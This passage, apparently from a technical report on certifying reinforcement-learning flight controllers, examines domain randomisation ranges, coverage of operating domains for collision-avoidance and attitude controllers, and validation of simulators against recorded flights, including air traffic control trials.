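Cha and colleagues added springs to the joints of a simulated humanoid after training. One set of policies had trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters, but no parameter in that simulator could imitate a spring. Told to walk at 0.8 metres per second, these policies managed 0.42 without the springs. With the springs, policies from two of the three training runs collapsed and the third made no forward progress. The springs do not explain the whole shortfall, because the policies were already slow without them. On the physical robot, though, policies trained in the same way walked on a laboratory floor but fell in every run on a soft gym mat.

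### Representing the list in the simulator

Part of the list for the attitude controller might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and a real applicant would need evidence for each.

| Source | Plausible range | Evidence for the range | Representation in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence | Gusts with a standard deviation of 0–3 m/s | Weather records for the intended routes | Filtered random noise at every step; intensity drawn once per episode |
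| Ice on the wings | 0–20% loss of lift | Wind-tunnel and flight tests | Reduced lift coefficient, worsening during the episode |
| Centre of gravity | 15–35% of the mean wing chord | Loading manual and fuel-burn calculations | Drawn once per episode, together with mass |
| Attitude sensor offset | ±0.3 degrees | Manufacturer's data and bench tests | Constant error, drawn once per episode |
| Actuator delay | 0.05–0.15 s | Bench tests of several units, hot and cold | Queue that holds back each command |
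| Actuator speed | 15–25 degrees per second | Bench tests under aerodynamic load | Upper limit on surface movement per step |
| Play in the linkage | 0–0.3 degrees | Maintenance records | Small commands that leave the surface where it is |
| Wake of another aircraft | Roll disturbance of up to 10 degrees per second | Wake measurements and separation rules | Rolling moment at a random time |

The turbulence entry is the easiest to represent because standard models exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Control for Autonomous Robots Mobility in Highly Uncertain Environments* (El Hariry, 2025) uses Dryden filters in a fixed-wing aircraft simulator to turn unrelated random numbers into gusts that build up and die away somewhat as real ones do. The ice entry is weaker because ice also changes the angle at which the wing stalls, and a simulator that only scales the lift coefficient omits this change,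 whatever range the applicant chooses.

Some entries in the list are linked and need to be sampled together. Burning fuel reduces the mass and moves the centre of gravity at the same time, so drawing the two values independently would produce aircraft that cannot exist. Such implausible combinations can teach a policy the wrong lessons (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). Checking that training has sampled the plausible combinations is a separate task.

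Domain randomisation then brings the list into training. At the start of each episode, the training program draws parameters $\xi$ from a distribution $p(\xi)$, for example one delay, one centre of gravity and one level of turbulence. It runs the episode with those values and draws again for the next. Each draw defines its own decision process, as *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, with its own transition probabilities $\hat{P}_\xi$. The policy maximises the average return over the whole family:

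$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J_{\hat{P}_\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

A policy can have a better average return than another and still fail disastrously in rare cases. Suppose one policy returns −10 for every draw, while another returns −5 for 99% of draws and −200, a crash, for the remaining 1%. The second has the better average, −6.95, so training to maximize the average would select it. If the parameter that determines whether the policy crashes is an unknown constant, selecting it means accepting a 1% chance that the whole fleet is unsafe.

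Worst-case training avoids this trade by maximising the lowest return in the range:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\xi \in \Xi} \; J_{\hat{P}_\xi}(\pi)$$

Training for the worst case looks more suitable for certification, but the most extreme value on the list then determines the result, however unlikely that value is. It also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to search for the worst parameters each time it evaluates a policy. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) describes a common shortcut, in which a second program learns to disturb the first, and reports that this often makes training unstable and gives only narrow robustness.

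Pessimism does not always help either. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) compared three ways of weighting randomised models on a simulated task of pushing a block into position. The pessimistic weighting generally did worst and the optimistic one did best. The paper's explanation is that good solutions to such tasks are few, and pessimism makes them even harder to find. This is weak evidence against worst-case training for aircraft, because the study tested a controller that plans as it goes rather than a learned policy, and flight has none of the abrupt contacts that cause the difficulty.

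### How wide the ranges should be

The simplified attitude controller, with its single gain $k$ and actuator delay $\tau$, is simple enough to show what the choice of range does. Suppose that a gust suddenly tilts the aircraft by $\theta_0$. As long as $k\tau < \pi/2$, the accumulated squared error is

$$\frac{\theta_0^2}{2k} \cdot \frac{1 + \sin k\tau}{\cos k\tau}$$

For a known delay, the best gain satisfies $k\tau = \cos k\tau$, which gives $k\tau \approx 0.739$. The best gain for the real delay of 0.1 seconds is therefore about 7.4 per second. The table shows the gains that minimise the average error (with every delay in the range equally likely) or the worst error, and the result of each on the real aircraft.

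| Delays in training | Gain from average case | Error on the aircraft | Gain from worst case | Error on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02–0.04 s | 23 | Unstable | 18 | Unstable |
| 0.05–0.15 s | 6.6 | 1% above the minimum | 4.9 | 11% above the minimum |
| 0–0.5 s | 2.1 | 1.9 times the minimum | 1.5 | 2.6 times the minimum |

A narrow range that excludes the true values produces an unstable aircraft under either method, so worst-case training does not protect against a bad list. A very wide range produces a stable but sluggish aircraft. For a safety case, making the range too wide is clearly the better mistake, unless it leaves the controller too slow to recover from an upset.

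Theory for a broader class of systems agrees. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, derive a limit on how much worse a randomised controller performs than the best possible one. It includes the term

$$2\,\mathrm{tr}(V H)$$

where $V$ describes the spread of the sampled parameters and $H$ how strongly the control cost reacts to errors in each. Wide ranges are therefore expensive for influential parameters, such as the delay above, and cheap for the rest. In numerical tests, randomised and worst-case controllers both stabilised a system after fewer experiments than a controller that took the estimated parameters as exact. With more data, the randomised controller improved faster than the worst-case one. The proofs assume that some setting of the model matches the real system, and Fujinami and colleagues leave missing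 physics to future work.

Flight experiments show the same pattern. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained policies to race a small drone through gates, randomly varying each model parameter by up to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of its measured value. The policy trained without randomisation scored highest in simulation, passing 46 gates in twelve seconds, but passed only five to seven on the real drone. Selecting by simulated score alone would therefore have picked the one policy that failed in flight. The 10% policy passed 38 or 39 real gates at an average of about 7.1 metres per second, and the 30% policy passed 37 at about 6.4.

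How widely to vary a parameter depends on the vehicle and on how well someone has measured it, so ten percent is not a general recommendation. In the setting that worked best for their humanoid, Cha and colleagues varied link masses by up to 40%. The robot's error in forward speed in simulation was 0.20 metres per second with that setting, compared with 0.35 for narrower ranges and 0.27 for wider ones.

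The shape of the distribution matters as well as its limits. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if almost no probability lies near that value. If an applicant drew delays from a bell curve centred on 0.03 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.02 seconds, only about one episode in 4,000 would have a delay of 0.1 seconds or more. The policy would then get almost no training on such delays, even if the declared range included them.

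Software can set the ranges instead of an engineer. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges as the policy improves, and a method called SimOpt, which adjusts them until simulated motions match recorded ones. Automatic widening produces ranges that reflect what the policy can handle, which may be very different from what the aircraft will meet. Ranges fitted to recordings give a certification authority better evidence of deployment conditions. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a version that fits the distribution to existing data before training begins. However, if the recordings came only from calm flights, the fitted ranges would not represent rougher conditions.

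### Testing a learned flight controller against the list

*Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Neumark, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft, shows what testing individual entries can reveal. Neumark trained networks to control the pitch angle in a simplified linear model of the university's Cessna Citation II research aircraft. One, a feedforward network, computes each command from the current inputs alone. Another has a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries information over from earlier steps. Neumark also tuned a conventional linear controller by hand.

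The training simulator included the elevator's gradual response to commands but no other sensor or actuator effects. Neumark tested with four effects switched on and off in all 16 combinations: sensor noise and offset, delays, a limit of 20 degrees per second on elevator speed, and the gradual response. A detailed nonlinear simulator represented the real aircraft. A controller passed if its average tracking error stayed below 10% of the commanded signal and its elevator commands changed by less than 0.1 radians per second on average. The table gives both measures for a smoothly varying pitch command in the nonlinear simulator.

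| Effects present | LSTM network | Feedforward network | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual response only, as in training | 6.0%; 0.028 | 7.9%; 0.016 | 4.6%; 0.031 |
| Gradual response, noise and offset | 6.0%; 0.064 | 8.5%; 0.41 | 4.6%; 0.54 |
| Gradual response and delays | 6.8%; 0.030 | 8.2%; 0.020 | 5.1%; 0.47 |
| Gradual response and speed limit | 6.0%; 0.028 | 7.9%; 0.016 | 38.2%; 0.34 |
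| All four | 6.9%; 0.067 | 8.8%; 0.38 | 71.3%; 0.27 |
| None | 5.9%; 0.024 | 7.4%; 7.8 | 4.6%; 0.024 |

The LSTM network passed every test. The feedforward network reacted to sensor noise as if the aircraft were moving, and sent the elevator a stream of needless corrections. It did far worse in the last row, where the elevator responded instantly. The network's commands then changed almost 500 times as fast as under training conditions, although the pitch angle was barely affected. A list of only the ways equipment can be worse than the simulator would omit this case, which a maintenance shop could cause by fitting a faster actuator.

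Combinations matter because two effects can degrade tracking far more together than separately. The linear controller's tracking error was 4.6% with only the speed limit and 4.6% with only the gradual response, but 38.2% with both. Comparing this result with the networks' is unfair to conventional control, because Neumark deliberately left the speed limit out of the linear controller's tuning and notes that it could be retuned for the limit. The networks had not trained with the limit either, but they did receive the measured elevator position as an input.

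Neumark also tried including the elevator's speed limit in training, and the policies learned badly. At 20 degrees per second, the elevator needs 1.6 seconds to cross its full range, so the program could not explore the available actions properly. A more realistic simulator is therefore not always better for training. An applicant could reasonably leave an effect out of training if the tests include it and the authority knows it was left out.

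The results apply to particular policies more than to a type of network. Neumark trained ten LSTM networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Four met both limits at some point under training conditions, and two did so with all four effects present in the linear model. Five of the ten feedforward networks met them under training conditions, and none did with all four effects. The table covers one selected policy of each kind, at one speed, weight and altitude, without turbulence. Most effects also had a single strength. When Neumark raised the command delay from 10 to 50 milliseconds in the linear model, the LSTM policy took about four seconds to settle after a sudden change in the commanded pitch, and the feedforward policy kept oscillating.

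### Validating the ranges

Validation with few measurements supports only modest claims. If a manufacturer tests 30 randomly chosen actuators and all their delays fall within the declared range, it can say with 95% confidence that at most about 10% of such actuators fall outside it. The manufacturer would have to test about 300, with the same result, to lower that bound to 1%.

The sample also has to include the configurations that will fly. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports the parameters of a 40-gram drone with and without propeller guards. The guards add only 10% to its mass, but they raise its resistance to rolling (moment of inertia) by 83% because the extra weight sits far from the centre. If an applicant measured only the bare drone, even a generous range of 30% either way would not cover the moment of inertia with guards fitted,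 although fitting them is a routine change of equipment.

### Matching the simulated vehicle to the real one

Ribeiro and colleagues set separate requirements for the simulated vehicle because a policy learns the vehicle's limits only indirectly, from how the vehicle responds in training. At Level D, the applicant declares that the simulated vehicle is a fair representation. Level C requires test cases that show this, and Level B requires a "highly faithful representation". Level A requires training with real data from the vehicle but does not specify whether data from one aircraft is enough for a whole fleet.

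The applicant must compare the performance limits of the simulator and the vehicle, and check whether the policy will command anything the vehicle cannot do. An elevator limited to 20 degrees per second can move only 0.4 degrees in a fiftieth of a second. If the simulated elevator has no such limit, the policy may learn to rely on jumps of 10 degrees. The applicant must also compare response times. In Neumark's model, the elevator has completed about 73% of a small movement after a tenth of a second, but a policy trained with an elevator that responds instantly would act as if the movement were complete.

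Degradation is harder to cover, since Ribeiro and colleagues assume that the policy has learned with a vehicle whose performance never changes. They require safeguards at Levels B and A that detect when the vehicle no longer performs as expected. Training on worn equipment as well as new would reduce how often the safeguards have to act. Some degradation is harmless. Ferede and colleagues flew each policy three times on one battery, from full to nearly empty, and the 10% policy's score fell by less than 1%. But a weak battery affects all four of a drone's motors about equally, so a single sticking actuator on an aircraft would be a more demanding test.

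### What the list leaves out

Studying the listed entries cannot prove that the list is complete, but hazard analysis makes the search for missing ones systematic. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work out what happens if each part fails. This could easily miss the actuator delay, because an actuator with a normal delay has not failed. In a fault tree analysis, they start from a bad outcome, such as a growing pitch oscillation, and work back through its possible causes. This has a good chance of identifying the delay, because a controller that acts on old information can cause such an oscillation.

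Ribeiro and colleagues also require simulations of hazards and rare events before deployment, and they require the applicant to declare how well it understands the effects and probability of each. Such simulations can uncover dangerous combinations of known effects, but they cannot produce an effect that nobody has programmed.

Another approach is to train against disturbances that nobody has specified in advance. For each episode, Cha and colleagues generated a neural network with random weights, which applied forces to the robot's joints and body depending on the robot's state. Policies trained this way still walked at 0.36 metres per second with the unexpected springs, and policies from every training run stayed upright on the gym mat. The method still requires a list, since Cha and colleagues had to choose the maximum force and simulated delays separately.

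Data from service can reveal effects that everyone overlooked. If an effect occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, a flight-test programme of 1,000 hours has about a 1% chance of encountering it, while a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would encounter it about 30 times a year. Flight recordings would then expose it, but the policy would already be controlling passenger aircraft unless it had first entered service on cargo or uncrewed aircraft, as the FAA's roadmap favours.

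## Comparing the range of states in training with the range in operation

Ribeiro and colleagues ask the applicant to compare the states feasible in operation with the states in which developers tested the policy. "Range of states" can mean at least four things, and the same test programme can appear to cover the whole range under one meaning and almost none of it under another.

The simplest meaning is a lower and an upper limit for each variable, such as 120 to 450 knots for airspeed and 0 to 40,000 feet for altitude. The limits form a box, but an aircraft cannot use all of it. An aeroplane that flies comfortably at a true airspeed of 130 knots near the ground would stall at that speed at 40,000 feet, where the air is a quarter as dense. Removing such combinations leaves the jointly feasible set. The reachable set contains the states that the aircraft can get into from its permitted starting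 states while a particular policy is flying and the declared disturbances act on it. The visited distribution describes how much of its time the aircraft spends in each state. Over an episode of $T$ steps it is

$$d_P^\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Pr(s_t = s \mid \rho_0, \pi, P)$$

| Meaning | What determines it | Question it can answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on each variable | Declared conditions | Are the training limits at least as wide as the operational ones? | Untested combinations inside the limits |
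| Jointly feasible set | Physics of the vehicle and its surroundings | Have developers tested every combination that can occur? | Which combinations the policy leads to |
| Reachable set | Physics, disturbances and policy | Can the policy lead the aircraft out of the tested region? | How often it gets near the edge |
| Visited distribution | All of these, and how likely each disturbance is | Does training concentrate on the states that are common in service? | Rare states with severe consequences |

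### Why a new policy visits different states

The simplified pitch controller shows how strongly the policy affects the last two rows. Leave out the actuator delay, and let a gust shift the pitch error $\theta$ by up to half a degree either way at each of the fifty steps in a second:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - 0.02k)\,\theta_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.5^\circ$$

If every gust pushes the same way, the error approaches $25/k$ degrees, which is 5 degrees with a gain $k$ of 5 per second and 12.5 degrees with a gain of 2. If all gust sizes are equally likely, the standard deviation of the error is 0.66 degrees with a gain of 5 and 1.03 degrees with a gain of 2. The same aircraft in the same gusts then spends almost no time more than 3 degrees off target with a gain of 5, but about 0.3% of its time with a gain of 2. Developers who tested the gain of 5 and then switched to 2 would have almost no data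 on errors above 3 degrees.

Since the policy, the dynamics and the starting states jointly determine which states occur, a change in the visited states does not reveal its own cause. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, treat such a change as an effect and look for its source in the components of the interaction. They discuss a formula for how much more likely a sequence of states and actions is in training than in operation. If training uses policy $\pi'$, operation uses $\pi$ and both begin from the same starting states, the ratio is

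$$\prod_t \frac{\hat{p}_t}{p_t} \cdot \frac{q'_t}{q_t}$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities of the transition at step $t$ in the simulator and on the aircraft, and $q'_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that $\pi'$ and $\pi$ pick the action taken at that step. An applicant who flies the same frozen policy in the simulator and on the aircraft makes the second fraction 1, so any remaining difference comes from the simulator. Small differences compound quickly. If the simulator makes each transition in a 1,000-step flight 1% more likely than it really is, it makes the whole flight about 21,000 times more likely.

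The surroundings can also change which states the controller visits without changing any limit. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a simulated car, which can drive fast in light traffic but has to drive slowly in dense traffic. A policy trained in light traffic would have little experience of low speeds, even if the declared range of speeds started at zero.

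Policies trained on recordings have a similar problem. They learn from the states that an expert visited but then encounter the states that their own actions produce, as *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains. A policy trained in a simulator encounters the states its own actions produce from the start, but moving to real hardware can change them abruptly. According to *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), the real dynamics can carry a robot into states that it rarely encountered in simulation. If the policy continues to learn there, it may overestimate how good some actions are and move the robot into even less familiar states. Freezing the policy prevents this feedback loop, but the aircraft can still enter the unfamiliar states.

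### Full ranges with an almost empty grid

Suppose a manufacturer divides aircraft mass and turbulence intensity into ten bins each. It first tests the lightest aircraft in calm air, then raises both variables together until it reaches the heaviest aircraft in the roughest air. The tests cover the full range of each variable but only ten of the 100 combinations. One of the untested combinations is the lightest aircraft in the roughest air, where gusts move the aircraft most.

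Real test data can be even sparser. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, examined 1.97 million records from their earlier work on VerticalCAS, a research system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They had not designed the original scenarios for coverage. They divided the relative altitude into 100 bins, the aircraft's own vertical rate into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which gives 192,000 cells. There were enough records to put ten in each cell, but the records filled only 6,455 cells, or 3.36%.

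Stefani and colleagues then removed combinations that they considered impossible or harmless. With $\tau$ seconds left to the closest approach, they kept relative altitudes up to

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\; 100 + \tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right) \text{ feet}$$

because an aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute cannot come within 100 feet of a level-flying intruder from farther away. At ten seconds the limit is 633 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells, of which the data filled 2,001, or 2.62%. More than two thirds of the cells that the data had filled were among those removed.

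The altitude limit is sound because it holds whatever advisory the system issues, as long as the intruder stays level. Removing the diverging encounters is riskier. Suppose an aircraft is below an intruder and descending, and a faulty network issues an advisory to climb. The mistake makes a safe encounter dangerous, in a cell that the method no longer requires anyone to test. When the component under test controls the motion, an applicant should exclude a state only if no action available to that component could make it dangerous.

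This method counts a cell as covered if it contains at least one record. Stefani and colleagues stress that this shows only that someone has exercised the region, since the network may still have given the wrong advice there. Kaakai and colleagues describe a car-industry practice that comes closer to evidence of safety, in which engineers split the ODD into small partitions and tie each to its own validation tests. Measures without a grid have other weaknesses. The smallest convex boundary around the data, for example, hides any gaps inside it.

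### Sampling a space that is too large to fill

Eight variables with ten bins each produce $10^8$ cells. A million starting conditions can fall in at most a million of them, or 1%. The later states of each episode reach fewer new cells than their number suggests, because consecutive states are close together and a good controller keeps returning the aircraft to the same few cells around its target. Reaching every cell with random starting conditions would take about 1.9 billion episodes. At twenty seconds each, that is 1,200 years of simulated flight.

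Combinatorial coverage aims only to include every combination of values for any two, three or four variables. The table shows the coverage from a million starting conditions if the developers draw all eight variables uniformly and independently.

| Variables considered together | Possible combinations | Expected share covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,800 | Practically 100% |
| 3 | 56,000 | Practically 100% |
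| 4 | 700,000 | Practically 100% |
| 5 | 5.6 million | 99.995% |
| 6 | 28 million | 63% |
| 7 | 80 million | 9.5% |
| 8 | 100 million | 1% |

An applicant could truthfully report the same million episodes as complete coverage or as 1% coverage. Which figure matters depends on how many conditions must coincide for the policy to fail. The linear controller in Neumark's thesis lost track of its target when a limit on elevator speed coincided with the elevator's gradual response, so testing all pairs of conditions would have exposed the problem. A failure that requires seven particular conditions to coincide would probably go unnoticed.

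Rare-event sampling, which the Delft framework also calls for, looks for failures directly. Suppose the bank angle exceeds 60 degrees in one episode per million. Ordinary random testing would need about 100 million episodes to estimate that rate to within roughly 10%. Subset simulation, a technique Stefani and colleagues discuss, divides the event into steps that are each fairly likely. Developers run a batch of episodes, keep the 10% with the largest bank angles, generate new conditions similar to those, and repeat. Six steps with a probability of 0.1 each correspond to one in a million, and the procedure may take only tens of thousands of episodes. Subset simulation can still overlook a second kind of failure that does not begin with a large bank angle. The estimate also applies only to the policy tested, so developers must repeat the procedure after retraining.

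Developers can also weight each cell by exposure (the share of flight time spent there) and by the severity of a failure. The failure probabilities the FAA permits fall by a factor of 100 from one severity class to the next, which suggests weights of 1 for minor effects, 100 for major and 10,000 for hazardous. Cruise in smooth air might take up 99% of flight time, a turbulent approach 1%, and a steep bank near the ground 0.01%, with failures causing at worst minor, major and hazardous effects respectively. Multiplying exposure by severity would give each of the three about a third of the tests. Weighting by exposure alone would give the steep bank one test in 10,000.

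The exposure figures depend on the policy and may come from the simulator whose accuracy is in doubt. If that simulator never produces a certain state, the state gets no weight and no tests. Stefani and colleagues instead require at least one test in every relevant cell and would drop improbable cells only if the authority agreed. For a learned controller, it seems sensible to require full coverage on a coarse grid and distribute the remaining tests by weight.

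### Completeness and representativeness in the MLEAP project

Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out MLEAP, a two-year research project that EASA commissioned to find practical ways of meeting its objectives for machine learning. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) uses EASA's definitions of completeness and representativeness. Completeness, which concerns the feasible set, requires a dataset to sufficiently cover the entire ODD, and the applicant's data requirements specify what counts as sufficient. Representativeness, which concerns the visited distribution, requires the dataset's key characteristics to have a distribution similar to that of the inputs in operation.

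Developers have to over-represent rare cases for a model to learn them, which makes the training data less representative of operation. For example, severe turbulence might occur on one flight in 1,000 but in a quarter of the training episodes. Developers can correct for this when they estimate performance by giving each severe episode a weight of 0.001/0.25, or 0.004, and each of the others a weight of 0.999/0.75, or about 1.33. This correction does not change the policy itself, which may have become more cautious in calm air than it needs to be.

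The MLEAP Consortium found almost no tools designed to measure either property, so it tried building indicators from more general ones, such as entropy and the similarity between samples. Entropy measures how evenly data are spread over the cells:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the data in cell $c$. The quantity $e^H$ can serve as an effective number of cells. If a controller spends 99% of its time in one cell and divides the rest equally among 99 others, it covers all 100 cells, but the effective number is only 1.1. A low value is not necessarily bad, because a controller that holds its target well will produce one.

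None of the methods the consortium tested directly measured completeness or representativeness, and all needed expert interpretation. More fundamentally, an objective estimate requires knowing the true extent and distribution of what the data are supposed to represent. The consortium's development process is also meant for supervised learning on data collected beforehand, although its report says that others could extend the process. In its drone collision-avoidance case, a network has to reproduce an existing lookup table, so developers can list the table's inputs in advance, but they cannot do this for an attitude controller whose actions produce its next inputs.

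Some of the methods still apply if developers separate the variables the policy influences from those it does not. An attitude controller has no effect on the wind, the loaded mass or the manufacturing variation in the actuators. Engineers can compare the simulated distributions of these variables with weather records, loading data and bench tests, just as they would check a fixed dataset. The bank angle and pitch rate depend on the policy, so engineers can compare them fairly only with flight data recorded with the same policy. Developers can also calculate entropy and grid coverage from simulator logs, but they have to recalculate both for each new version of the policy.

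Reachability analysis, which MLEAP covers under robustness, is better suited to interactive control. It combines the network with a model of the aircraft and calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state possible at the next step, then repeats the calculation from that set. If every set stays within the tested region, the policy cannot take the aircraft out of that region under the modelled disturbances. Such formal methods are hard to apply to large networks and many variables, and their guarantees hold only for the model $\hat{P}$.

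### Deriving the domain of a collision-avoidance component

Coverage figures also depend on who set the limits and how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, derives the limits step by step for PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system with separate neural components for vertical and horizontal advice.

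The analysis begins with a concept of operations, which describes the users, their tasks and typical scenarios. This is used to draw up a table of operating conditions for the whole system, which includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots, and climb and descent rates up to 5,000 feet per minute, but excludes adverse weather. The system is then broken into functions, and those that use machine learning are identified. For each learned component, each entry in the table is classified as a physical range, an influence on how the data are distributed, or irrelevant.

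The next step is to convert the entries into the quantities the component receives. The vertical component needs the difference in altitude between the two aircraft rather than the altitude of either. If one climbs and the other descends, each at 5,000 feet per minute, the difference can change by 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds the component looks ahead, so the declared range for the difference is 10,000 feet either way. The grid Stefani and colleagues used for a similar component extended only 1,500 feet either way, so their 2.62% would have been even lower against these wider limits.

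Werner and colleagues also add sensor characteristics and ask experts to review the result. Two of the additions are optimistic. They set the GPS error to zero because they consider large errors uncommon, and they set the pilot's reaction time to zero, as previous research had done. If two aircraft are closing vertically at 3,000 feet per minute, a pilot who takes five seconds to respond loses 250 feet of separation. A test set could cover this domain completely without testing any delay in the pilot's response.

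The table has a column for the distribution of each variable, but Werner and colleagues filled it in only for constants. They say the other entries depend on the collected data and have to wait until those data exist. That makes the check circular, because a dataset will always match a distribution derived from it. The applicant needs an independent source for the column, such as radar recordings of real encounters. For a learned controller, the applicant also has to state which policy produced the distribution.

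Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format cannot express conditions that involve several variables or change over time. The system-level table therefore allows every combination of values within the individual ranges, including an aeroplane flying at zero knots at 66,000 feet. An applicant who used the table as a coverage target would have to remove such combinations first.

They compare their horizontal domain favourably with an earlier one from MLEAP that listed only six variables. Theirs is more informative, with 18 entries that include the type of aircraft and how quickly it can turn. But it covers the next 60 seconds, compared with 101 for MLEAP's, and distances up to 122,000 feet, compared with about 185,000. A more detailed description can therefore cover a smaller region, so an authority should compare the limits as well as the number of entries.

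### Who keeps the aircraft inside a declared safe range

The fallback that Ribeiro and colleagues offer, declaring a safe range where nobody can define the possible one, replaces a prediction about the environment with a condition on use. Somebody then has to show that operation meets the condition. The applicant could try to do so by proving that the policy never leaves the range by itself. If $f$ gives the next state and $W$ is the set of disturbances, the proof has to establish that

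$$f(s, \pi(s), w) \in S_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for all } s \in S_{\text{safe}},\; w \in W$$

A smaller declared range is not necessarily easier to defend. In the pitch example with a gain of 5, a safe range of 5 degrees either way passes this test, but a range of 4 degrees fails because an error of 4 degrees can become 4.1 at the next step.

The proof also depends on the half-degree limit on gusts. An applicant who knows that limit could usually have calculated the range of possible states instead of using the fallback. In an open-ended environment the applicant has no such limit, so the fallback works only if someone else keeps the disturbances within $W$.

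Ribeiro and colleagues do not explicitly require anyone to show that the aircraft will rarely leave its tested range. Level B requires safeguards against rare events, and Level A adds safeguards that predict when the policy is about to leave that range. Both levels require the system to detect an exit, but detecting exits is a separate problem from showing that they are rare. Levels C and D do not require detection, so an applicant at either level could declare a safe range without anyone having to check that the aircraft stays in it.

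The operator is the obvious choice to enforce some limits. An airline can forbid departures into forecast severe turbulence, although forecasts are sometimes wrong. The framework of Werner and colleagues requires crews not to use the system in excluded conditions, or to switch it off if they encounter them. Because PYCASX excludes all adverse weather, a crew that flew into a storm would have to recognise the condition and continue without the system's collision advice.

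The PYCASX table assumes that an intruder broadcasts its position and climbs or descends at no more than 5,000 feet per minute, but nobody on board the aircraft using the table can enforce these limits. Airspace rules can require the broadcast, and radar records can show how often aircraft exceed the vertical rate, but the manufacturer controls neither. An authority that accepts a safe range should therefore ask the applicant who is responsible for keeping operation within each limit and what evidence that party can supply.

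## Showing that the simulator responds as the real system does

Two environments can contain the same states and still respond differently to an action. Suppose moving the elevator by 5 degrees raises the real aircraft's nose at 3 degrees per second and the simulated aircraft's nose at 4. Both can reach every pitch angle in the declared range, so comparing their state ranges won't reveal the error. To detect it, engineers have to give both aircraft the same command in the same state and compare what happens next. An applicant needs this kind of evidence for the part of the Delft declaration on transitions.

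### Replaying recorded commands

Engineers first choose quantities that matter to the task. For the attitude controller, the pitch rate in the first half second after an elevator command matters more than the airspeed ten minutes later. They then record real flights and keep some out of model building, since the simulator will agree with a flight that was used to set its constants. These held-out flights should include commands as abrupt as the policy's, because gentle manoeuvres hardly reveal a delay that is missing from the simulator.

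Next, the engineers start the simulator in a recorded state, feed it the recorded actions for $h$ steps, and measure how far a chosen quantity $x$ ends up from its recorded value:

$$e_t(h) = \left|\hat{x}_{t+h} - x_{t+h}\right|$$

The result depends strongly on $h$. If the simulated pitch rate is always wrong by 0.1 degrees per second, the pitch angle is wrong by 0.002 degrees after one step and by 1 degree after ten seconds. A short replay isolates the response to a single action, while a long one shows how errors build up but also counts drift that a working controller would correct. Reporting both makes sense, each with its average and spread across flights.

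Engineers should set the threshold for an acceptable error before they see the results, so that they can't choose one to fit them. A sensible threshold is hard to derive for a training simulator because it depends on the policy, which does not exist yet when engineers validate the simulator. For example, the simplified pitch controller with a gain of 7.4 per second stays stable up to a delay of about 0.21 seconds. If the simulator has a delay of 0.1 seconds, an error of 0.05 seconds is tolerable. With a gain of 15 per second, the limit falls to 0.105 seconds, and the same error could make the aircraft unstable. Engineers can either limit in advance how aggressively the policy may act or repeat the check after training.

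The last step is to state the flight conditions to which the result applies, because a simulator that matches a light aircraft at 200 knots has not been shown to match a heavy one at 400 knots.

### Two replays from air traffic control

One example is Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It has built a digital twin, a simulator linked to operational data, in which AI agents learn to direct aircraft. An action here is a clearance, such as an instruction to climb or to turn left by 30 degrees, and a transition covers the six seconds between radar updates.

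Part of the twin copies the simulator on which NATS trains its human controllers. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, checked the copy against logs of trainees' exercises from November 2024 to June 2025. They gave the twin the starting positions, wind and clearances from the logs and compared the resulting flight paths with the logged ones. Instructors suggested that the paths should differ by no more than 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the minimum distances that controllers must keep between aircraft. The instructors thought smaller errors were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict.

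| Exercise | Runs | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error | Aircraft within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

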